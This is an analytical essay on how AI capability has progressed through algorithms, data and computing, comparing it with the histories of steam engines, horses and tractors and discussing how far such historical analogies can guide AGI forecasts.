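Neural networks were also useful before fast chips arrived, and in that respect were more like Newcomen's engine than Leonardo's aerial screw. In the 1990s, banks used networks designed by Yann LeCun and his colleagues to read handwritten cheques.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in his 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that the brain's complexity, efficiency and mysteriousness don't show that AGI is far off. Birds are also complex, efficient and mysterious, but people learned to fly with much simpler machines. He compared computing power to engine power. Once engines gave enough power for their weight, inventors needed only a few years of trial and error to build a working aeroplane. Kokotajlo thought AGI might likewise follow fairly soon after networks approached the brain in size and length of training.

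This is a good reply to the argument from the brain's complexity, but it leaves out much of what the Wright brothers did. In December 1903, Samuel Langley's aeroplane, which had a 52-horsepower engine, fell into the Potomac River. Nine days later the Wrights flew with a 12-horsepower engine. They had spent years learning to control gliders, which they could not have learned from having a stronger engine. Engineers can also calculate how much power a wing needs, but nobody knows how to calculate how much computing power intelligence needs.

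Computing is also more important to AI than engine power was to flight, because researchers use it to test new designs as well as to run finished ones. A powerful engine doesn't help anyone design a wing, but more computing can help AI researchers find the missing ideas sooner.

### What each change was worth

In 2013 Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware to progress in several areas, including chess, Go and physics simulations. The algorithms improved mostly in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. Hernandez and Brown, who quote her results in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that the computing needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. A later statistical study of language models estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. None of these totals shows whether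 the gain came from a few ideas or many.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, rebuilt older designs and trained them alongside newer ones for comparison. The oldest was the LSTM, the leading kind of language network before the transformer. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a transformer can look back directly at any earlier word. The researchers also replaced the newer parts of a modern transformer with older versions to see how much more computing it needed to predict text equally well.

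Most of the individual changes saved less than half the computing. Together they saved less than the separate results suggested, presumably because some of the savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the move from the LSTM, gives 21.7, but the modern transformer needed only 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach the same fairly easy target.

For a harder target, however, the saving was 29-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found that a model's avoidable error falls as a power of the computing used to train it, and that it falls faster for transformers. If the error is proportional to *C*^(−*a*), where *C* is the computing, then the saving from switching designs is

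saving = constant × *C*^(1 − *a*(LSTM)/*a*(transformer)).

If the LSTM's exponent *a* were three-quarters of the transformer's, for example, the factor saved by switching to the transformer would grow as the fourth root of the computing, so a training run 10,000 times larger would make that factor ten times larger. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measured curves and estimated the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and several hundredfold for those of 2023.

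They found only one other change whose value depended on scale, a correction to a rule for allocating computing power. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most extra computing power into larger models. DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, and used this finding to train a model called Chinchilla.

| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain |
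| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the savings multiply. Together, two changes account for 88% of the gain.

The estimate for 2017 is close to the higher of the two gains that Christiano read from the original transformer paper. He counts a single idea as a breakthrough if it is worth more than a fourfold increase in computing power. The transformer is the only idea in the table that passes this test. The corrected spending rule falls just short, and the smaller changes fall well short.

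The 352-fold figure is much less certain than the small-scale results. The largest LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 arithmetic operations, while the estimate applies to runs of 1.3 × 10^22, more than 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls an extrapolation this long heroic. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, and the two main changes still supplied most of the gain. But they admit that better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap, and researchers have put less effort into tuning LSTMs than transformers.

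The count also treats the transformer as one idea. Researchers had been using attention, the mechanism that lets a model look back at earlier words, in translation systems since 2014. The main step in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) was to build a network mostly out of attention and drop the part that read words in order. A historian could reasonably count these as two ideas, as with Newcomen's combination of a piston and a separate boiler.

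### Why ideas and computing are hard to separate

If an idea becomes more valuable with scale, part of its benefit comes from computing power. The transformer's estimated advantage grew more than fourfold between 2017 and 2023, although the basic idea stayed the same. Stronger boilers similarly made Woolf's second cylinder worth having.

Progress has therefore been very different for large and small developers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms made a training run of 10^16 operations only about 20 times more efficient, compared with a 32-fold gain from a decade of faster hardware. Only companies that could afford enormous training runs saw algorithms improve their efficiency by a factor of thousands.

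The measured speed of progress also depends on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The series appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but it is always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero. Measured efficiency can therefore rise steadily when developers use more computing power without adding new ideas.

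This is a problem for forecasts that treat better algorithms as a fixed multiplier on computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only if developers have enough computing to use them. In that case, even many excellent ideas arriving at once would not advance AI until developers had more chips.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data, which may explain part of the gap between their total and the earlier 22,000-fold estimate. Epoch AI's essay gives another reason to look at data. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, but the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

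Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the difference between older and newer models comes mostly from their training data, and he points to the large sums that AI companies pay for data. Older models trained mainly on random web pages, while newer ones train on large amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions, much of it generated by other models. Such data can raise a model's test scores without improving its other abilities equally. Millidge thinks an older model may do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, though there is little demand for that knowledge.

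Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment by Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague. They took seven published recipes for building a model and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on every combination and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data was equivalent to using 12 times as much computing power, and better recipes to using 3.7 times as much.

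This is consistent with the large gain from the transformer, because the 2019 recipe was GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Patel and his colleague measured only later progress, and Gundlach and colleagues also found little gain from design changes in that period. The two results suggest one large step in design, followed by years of improvement in which data mattered more than design.

The improvement in data looks cumulative. It averaged about 1.5-fold a year and came from collecting more of the web, removing duplicates and training programs to pick out useful pages. Models trained on one newer collection, the Pile, scored much worse on these tests than models trained on the 2019 one, probably because the Pile included patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, which did not help with the tests.

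The gains from data and recipes overlap, though. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold, but switching both the recipe and the data from 2019 to 2025 versions improved efficiency by only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and his colleague describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. That may be true of the scores, but multiplying the savings in computing overstates the total by a factor of three.

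They also warn against concluding that design hardly mattered. Many changes to the recipe were meant to stop large training runs from breaking down, and an experiment on small models captures little of that benefit. If a run fails without a change, describing the change as saving a percentage of computing is misleading. Large models may also depend less on carefully chosen data, because they have room to learn from poor text as well as good.

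### How much came from computing

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast efficiency has been improving overall. Individual tests are a poor guide over long periods, because models soon get nearly everything right. The researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and placed models and tests on one scale, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. They then assumed that

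*capability* = *k* × ln(*training computing*) + *b*,

where *k* is the benefit of more computing and *b* the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, they used three families of LLaMA models from Meta, because models in the same family used the same methods at different sizes. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

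The estimate is very uncertain. One LLaMA family gives a factor of 4 and another gives 20, and the full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. The formula also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

Still, in a rough split based on the central estimate, better algorithms and data account for slightly more than half of the 0.55 units of capability that the best models gained each year. Computing for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, according to figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite. By the same formula, this growth adds 0.168 × ln(4.1), or 0.24 units. The two contributions add up to 0.53 units, close to the observed total.

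More recent accounts attribute less of AI's progress to computing power. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80% of progress to algorithms. Jared Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some of the most capable models anywhere at the time. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations if OpenAI had kept to the growth of earlier GPT models, but OpenAI used fewer than it had for GPT-4.5.

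These figures cover the training of finished models but leave out the experiments that led to the methods. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company could get most of its progress from new ideas and still need huge numbers of chips to find those ideas.

### The second large idea

Kaplan was replying to Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* a month earlier. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. Pachocki proposed using the loss as a shared measure of progress. Kaplan objected that capability can rise a great deal while the loss stays the same. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports the figures he gave for OpenAI's models:

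| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 were more capable. They are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining would, although reasoning models cost more to run. By that estimate, it is the second idea since 2012 to pass Christiano's fourfold mark.

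Progress also sped up at about this time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found that capability had risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before, though that date is some months before o1 was released. Their method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated records that contained none, so their finding is weak evidence by itself.

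Reasoning models depended on earlier work, much as AlexNet had depended on chips. AlphaGo had used reinforcement learning years before, but the method improves a language model's reasoning only if the model already reasons fairly well. Pachocki says GPT-4 was good enough at reasoning in steps that OpenAI set out to develop the skill. Better text prediction, which came from data, design and computing together, therefore made the next large idea possible.

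From 2012 to 2026, language models advanced through at least two large ideas, many small improvements and a great deal of computing power. This progress was mostly cumulative, because each stage produced something people could use. The remaining progress towards AGI may not be.

### How many ideas are still missing

Pachocki comes close to thinking that present methods are enough. He thinks most of what AI can do comes from one simple process, training a better predictor, and that other techniques mainly bring out existing abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a loss, or prediction error, of about 0.99. GPT-4 could reason usefully at 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which level. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

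The mathematics of 2026 supports him, since language models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis while still using neural networks. But reasoning models show that the extra techniques can matter as much as the predictor. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in that time came from later stages of training. Pachocki also expects new ideas, saying that researchers in this field have often missed simple insights for years and that AI could find many basic improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027.

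Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about how to make AI safe, argues in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom* that AI is missing one important thing, a fairly simple core of intelligence that the human brain uses and nobody has yet discovered. His main evidence is that people invented farming, science and computers with much the same brains as their ancestors and without examples to copy, whereas language models learned mostly by imitating what people had already written. He thinks that once a system with this core does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research and fairly little computing power.

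Human learning is good evidence that better learning methods exist. A person who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 150 million, while leading models train on tens of trillions of words and word fragments, at least 100,000 times as many. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that AI has made much progress on learning from fewer examples, and thinks developers have mainly supplied more and better data.

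The measured history of AI fits Byrnes's theory less well. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms developed since 2012 had cut the computing needed for small training runs by a factor of less than 100, even after including estimates for data. The transformer became important because companies could scale it up. An idea that produced superintelligence with little computing would be unlike anything in that record. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also makes it harder to believe that language models mainly imitate, since Claude developed arguments that Alpöge had not mastered. However, the success of language models doesn't rule out a much better method.

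Other researchers expect a small number of further breakthroughs. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in late 2025 that AGI would probably need one or two more on the scale of the transformer or AlphaGo. He says current systems are weak at continual learning and long-term planning, and are inconsistent. Sutskever's reason for returning to research is that models are much worse than people at applying what they learn to new situations. LeCun thinks predicting text does not teach a machine how the physical world works, so he is developing systems that learn from other data, such as video.

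These weaknesses are easier to observe than the missing core Byrnes describes, but fixing each one could take several new ideas or none. A larger model might improve at planning without a new idea, as GPT-4 did at reasoning. Continual learning might require separate advances in memory, in choosing what to remember and in learning new skills without losing old ones.

Steve Newman, a software engineer, doubts that anyone can yet list what AI still lacks. In Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025), he recalls the film shows at SIGGRAPH, the annual computer graphics conference, in the 1980s and 1990s. Each year's films added something important, such as shadows or hair that moved naturally. He would marvel at how real a character looked, then laugh a year later at how cartoonish its hair had been. He suggests that people can't see what a new AI lacks until a better one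 comes along.

If he is right, lists of one or two missing ideas are probably too short, as Sikorsky's early list of obstacles was for the helicopter. Newman also expects many missing parts because the human genome holds a few billion bits. He guesses that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of choices that evolution has tested, far more than the design of any language model does. Kokotajlo's point about birds is a good answer, because evolution's design may be much more complicated than the job requires.

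Newman's list included memory, continuous learning and perhaps judgement and insight. In August 2025 he thought models mostly solved hard mathematical problems by recalling an obscure theorem or by brute force, and he suspected that solving them with insight was more than a short step away. The results of 2026 came sooner than that suggests, although a proof of 17 million lines doesn't show how much of the work was insight. Computer graphics also differs from Leonardo's case because film studios could use each new effect at once, so nobody had to know how many were left.

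The timing depends heavily on how many more ideas are needed. In the 14 years after 2012, there were two ideas worth more than a fourfold increase in computing power, an average of one every seven years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more within two years is 25%, and the chance of at least two more is about 3%. If AI researchers made such ideas ten times as frequent, the chances would be 94% and 78%. Two events are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the comparison shows that the flood of discoveries Pachocki expects could matter more than whether one or two ideas are needed.

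Finding ideas faster may not be enough if they are hard to test. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm could make small models worse and large ones better, so researchers who tested it only on small models would discard it. Testing every idea on a large model would be far too expensive. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that a fixed supply of computing power would slow progress, but thinks the effect is probably small. Companies seem to compare each new model with a fairly recent one, and computing power grows only a few-fold in between, so little of the measured gain can come from the increase. To check this, he asks AI companies to publish figures on how well each year's new methods work with only the previous year's computing power.

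## Whether many small steps mean slow effects

If AGI needs many more ideas, it may seem that AI will change the economy slowly and that people will see the changes coming. The usual evidence for this is the steam engine, which needed many advances and had little effect on the economy for more than a century. The usual counterexample is the tractor, which replaced American farm horses within a few decades, after two centuries of work on engines.

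### How slowly steam spread

Jason Crawford (Roots of Progress, 2024) imagines an observer of Newcomen's engine in 1712 who predicts that engines will power factories, ships and carriages and make horses obsolete. The observer would have been right, but farmers were still ploughing with horses 200 years later. Engines took more than 50 years to become common in factories and about a century to move ships and trains. Mills had to wait for engines that produced rotary motion, and locomotives had to wait for high-pressure steam. Farms needed a lighter engine than steam could provide, because heavy machines damaged the soil.

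The effect on economic growth took even longer. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to annual growth in British output per worker. He included the gains from workers having more steam power and from each unit of power becoming cheaper to supply.

The second gain is the saving from cheaper steam power. In 1900 prices, a horsepower of steam cost a textile mill £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Britain had about 9.66 million steam horsepower by the end of that period, so the lower price saved about £37.7 million a year, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

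| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total (percentage points a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Added up, these figures mean that steam raised output per worker by only about 1% between 1760 and 1830, and by about 8% between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after Watt's patent.

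The estimates could be too low or too high. They leave out any help steam gave other industries in improving their own methods, which Crafts thinks was negligible before 1850 but perhaps important afterwards. They also count all investment in steam as a gain, although the owners would otherwise have invested some of that money elsewhere. Correcting either problem would probably not move the main effect to before 1830.

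But even steam had a fairly sudden phase. Its contribution to growth was ten times as large in 1830–1850 as in the 30 years before, mostly because of railways. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the country's railways were worth 30% of a year's national output. Someone in 1830 who judged steam by its effect on growth so far would have had little warning of this.

Steam may also be a poor guide to how long later technologies take to raise growth. Crafts points out that electricity gave American growth its main boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations, half the delay he gives for Watt's engine. Computing and telecommunications were faster still, adding 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain.

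### The argument that adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, because institutions, rules and habits take time to change. They therefore expect AI's large economic effects to take decades.

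Electric motors are an example of slow adoption. According to Crawford, they did not transform factory production until about 50 years after their invention. A factory owner gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the machines to suit the flow of work, which meant redesigning the whole factory.

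This argument doesn't depend on how many breakthroughs AI needs. If a single idea produced AGI tomorrow, hospitals would still have to test it and courts to decide who was liable for its mistakes. So someone can accept Yudkowsky's view that AGI will arrive suddenly and still expect most of the economy to change slowly, as long as the AGI doesn't take control.

The argument's weak point is that AI can do some of the work of adoption. An AI agent can rewrite a company's software so that the company can use it, whereas a motor could not redesign a factory. Adoption is already fast where there are few obstacles. The median researcher at OpenAI used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% from September. Other firms will probably be slower, because OpenAI makes the agents and its researchers are unusually keen to use them. Still, such a large increase in one month is hard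 to reconcile with the idea that adoption must take decades.

### What happened to the horses

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in his 2025 essay *Horses* that steady progress can have sudden effects. By his account, engines got about 20% better every decade for two centuries, and for most of that time the improvement didn't harm horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. He thinks AI could overtake human workers in the same way.

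His rate for engines is about right as an average. By Crafts's figures, coal use fell from about 30 pounds per horsepower-hour before Watt to 2 pounds in the early twentieth century, an improvement of roughly 21% a decade. But progress was uneven. The cost of steam power to a Manchester mill was £20.4 per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830, then fell by a third by 1850.

The loss of horses was slower than Jones says. The US Department of Agriculture's counts, rounded here, cover horses and mules on farms:

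| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Tractors (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1920 | 26 | 0.2 |
| 1930 | 19 | 0.9 |
| 1940 | 14 | 1.6 |
| 1950 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 1960 | 3 | 4.7 |

The number fell by about 60% between 1930 and 1950. It took about 45 years to fall by nearly 90%, from a peak around 1915 to 1960. The decline was fastest in the last 20 years of the table, when farms lost nearly 80% of their animals. Most city horses had already gone by 1930, so including them would make the decline look even more gradual. Still, the decline was quick for an animal that farmers had relied on for centuries.

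Engines had at first created more work for horses. Crawford quotes the American agricultural census of 1860, which recorded an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses" and noted that railways tended to raise their number and value. Trains carried goods between towns, but horses still had to haul them to and from the station. Someone checking in 1860 whether engines were replacing horses would have concluded the opposite.

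The tractor that finally replaced the horse, like the helicopter, needed the petrol engine, not an improved steam engine. Jones therefore treats two technologies as one line of progress. That doesn't undermine his main point, but someone who had followed only steam engines could not have predicted when farm horses would be replaced.

### Why steady improvement can cause a sudden switch

Suppose a job costs £40 with a horse and £100 with a machine, and the machine's cost falls by 20% every decade.

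| Years from the start | Cost with a machine | Cost with a horse | Cheaper option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | £100 | £40 | Horse |
| 10 | £80 | £40 | Horse |
| 20 | £64 | £40 | Horse |
| 30 | £51 | £40 | Horse |
| 40 | £41 | £40 | Horse |
| 50 | £33 | £40 | Machine |

The machine becomes cheaper after ln(0.4)/ln(0.8) = 4.1 decades, or 41 years. If everyone has the same costs and picks the cheaper option, nobody uses the machine for 41 years and then everybody does. Nothing special happens to the machine in year 41, and it may have taken one breakthrough or 50 to make it the cheaper option.

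In reality, costs differ from one user to another. If the job costs some farmers £30 with a horse and others £50, the farmers with the highest costs switch after 31 years and those with the lowest after 54. In general,

time from first switch to last = ln(*highest old cost* / *lowest old cost*) / *r*,

where *r* is the rate at which the logarithm of the machine's cost falls. A faster fall in cost shortens the switch as well as bringing it forward.

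| How fast the new cost falls | Old costs between £30 and £50 | Old costs between £10 and £100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% a decade | 23 years | 103 years |
| 50% a year | 9 months | 3.3 years |

British steam power resembles the slow case with widely varying costs. Water power was cheap for a mill on a good river but might be unavailable in a crowded town. By the figures Crafts uses, steam supplied 6% of the country's mechanical power in 1760, 21% in 1800, 47% in 1830 and 90% in 1870. Power from water wheels more than tripled over the same period, so at first steam mostly added to water power instead of replacing it. The switch was more abrupt in the United States, where steam became cheaper than water for manufacturers in most places only in the 1850s and supplied more power than water from the 1860s.

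Shipping switched from sail to steam one route at a time. A steamship had to carry its own coal, which on a long voyage left too little room for cargo. In 1870 steam was profitable on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s engines burned so much less coal that steamships could profitably sail from Britain to California. Shipping as a whole changed gradually, but the crews of sailing ships on any one route might have lost their work quite quickly.

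The example leaves out some things that would slow the switch. The old method may improve too, and if the horse's cost fell by 10% a decade, the machine would need 78 years to catch up instead of 41. A farmer with healthy horses might keep them until they were old. Early tractors ploughed well but weeded poorly between rows of crops, so many farmers who bought one kept some of their horses. Factories also needed time to build millions of tractors. Copying an AI system is much faster than building a tractor, although running the copies takes chips.

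### Steady and sudden progress in AI

In AI research, many small steps have sometimes added up quickly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model in the shortest time. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The 33-fold speedup came from 82 improvements averaging about 4% each.

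METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used the speedrun to look for the point at which AI becomes cheaper than people. Volunteers needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each on improving a recent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real gains, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that AI was better value than people only for budgets below a threshold, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. If that threshold keeps rising, AI will take over cheap improvements first and expensive ones later, much as steamships took over short routes first.

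METR is better known for measuring a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The time horizon doubled about every six months between the first two models and about every three and a half months between the last two. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. But even 5 hours would mean a doubling time of less than five months after o1.

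By November 2026 METR had added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the length of the tasks AI can do grows tenfold in a year. Steam engines took about 36 years to double the work they got from a pound of coal. The two measures are very different, but if AI's advantage over people grows at anything like METR's rate, many jobs could reach the point of switching to AI within a few years of one another.

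Change came much more abruptly in mathematics than in METR's trend. In mid-2024, AI still had trouble with high-school problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that over the 20 months to August 2025, the keepers of a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős marked 111 of them as solved, although people had solved some of those years earlier. The surge came in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

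Many of the year's results come from OpenAI's announcement of 6 October. According to *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026), the company's agents tried about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, using on average the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by its public models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the agents were mostly doing more than finding a single case that breaks a rule.

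A threshold could explain much of this. An open problem is one that people have tried and failed to solve, or have never got round to. An AI can improve for years on problems that people have already solved without reducing the number of open ones. Once it passes the best mathematicians in some respect, it can start on a stock of problems that has built up over decades. The size of the stock also matters. A model that can solve 0.1% of OpenAI's problems would solve four, which few people would notice, while one that can solve 9% produces hundreds of results at once.

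Part of the suddenness also came from trying thousands of problems at once and publishing the results together. A real leap in mathematical ability could have produced the same count, so the count alone isn't evidence that the underlying progress was smooth.

These results have had few practical effects so far. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 when he wrote about them that week. He also argues in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that direct practical use is a poor way to judge mathematics, because people usually find uses for new ideas once they understand them. The results affected mathematicians much faster. By early October, 28 Fields Medal winners had published an open letter warning that the AI companies' approach could close off lines of research without adding to understanding, and more than 8,000 colleagues had signed it.

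AI also does worse at work that is harder to check. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI's performance on real work inside companies is far behind METR's trend and falling further behind.

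OpenAI's figures partly support him. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate doubled to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, the length of task that agents completed half the time rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours. The later figure is less than a tenth of METR's highest, and the length doubled about every five months instead of every 3.6. That is still very fast. If the trend continued, the length would grow tenfold in less than a year and a half.

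How many breakthroughs a technology needs, how smoothly it improves and how fast its effects arrive are therefore three separate questions. Steam needed several breakthroughs, improved unevenly and took more than a century to affect growth much, while the NanoGPT volunteers made 82 small advances in about two years. The ceramic superconductor of 1987 was 140 years ahead of its trend, but nearly four decades later it has only specialised uses. Even if we knew that AGI needs exactly 20 more ideas, we would not know whether they will take two years or a century, or which jobs AI will do more cheaply than people before the last idea arrives.

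## When a past invention is good evidence about AI

People who compare AI with the steam engine or the helicopter are arguing by analogy. They notice that two cases share some features and infer that they share another. Philosophers have tried to work out what makes some of these arguments strong and others worthless.

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the Sun and turn on their axes, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought they might therefore have living creatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses this argument as an example of very weak support. None of the similarities Reid listed was known to produce life, so adding more similarities like these would not have strengthened his argument.

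Greater similarity between two cases can even make a conclusion drawn from comparing them less likely. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. That made it less like Antarctica than it is now but a better place for life, since microbes survive in Antarctica despite the cold.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that an analogy supports an inference only if the shared features are causally connected to the inferred feature and no known difference removes something essential to that connection. Physicists once reasoned about heat by comparing it to a flowing fluid. In Hesse's view, the comparison became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

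Her rule is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, such as its colour and its crooked path. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no cause linking this property to the other 12. He also wrote "Let the experiment be made" rather than rely on the list.

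Another philosopher, Paul Bartha, loosened the rule in 2010. He asks for some clear connection in the known case and some reason to think it could hold in the new one. John Norton thinks no general rule is possible. According to *Norton’s material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020), he holds that each analogy depends on some local fact. For example, Galileo could infer mountains on the Moon from points of light because shadows form there as they do on Earth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view gives little guidance when nobody knows whether the two cases share such a fact. Forecasters comparing AI with engines usually don't know whether they do.

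Still, Hesse's and Bartha's conditions rule out many similarities as evidence. It doesn't matter much that steam engines and AI both have many uses, or that both attracted huge investment. Early steam engines led to better ones because colliery owners would pay for a bad engine. The comparison is useful if AI also has customers who will pay for a bad version, and if nothing else about AI stops those purchases from leading to gradual progress.

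### Bombs, bookshops and base rates

In September 2021, some people following Christiano and Yudkowsky's debate argued about whether past inventions were relevant at all. Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, asked them to imagine an alien telling people in 1800 that totally new physics would lead to a bomb able to destroy a city. He then asked what probability those people should have given to the bomb also destroying the Earth.

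Bensinger thought there was almost nothing to learn from how fast boats and buildings had grown, because the answer depended on physics. Even a rough physical argument would have been more useful. He thought the same about AGI. In his view, the first steam engine and the first telescope had small effects because of how those machines work, and minds work differently. Human minds have also transformed the world once already. Judging AGI by the average technology, he said, is like walking into a bookshop and worrying that it won't have your book because most shops don't sell books.

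Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a regularity can be useful before anyone can explain it. If discoveries in many fields rarely have a large effect immediately, there is probably a reason, and it may apply to AI too. If 1 in 20 past technologies had such an effect, he would start with a 5% chance for a new one and adjust as he learned the details. He compared this to estimating the chance that Alice, a stranger, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. He would start below 10%, go somewhat higher if he heard that she loved Halloween, and go much higher if he heard that she ran a haunted house every year.

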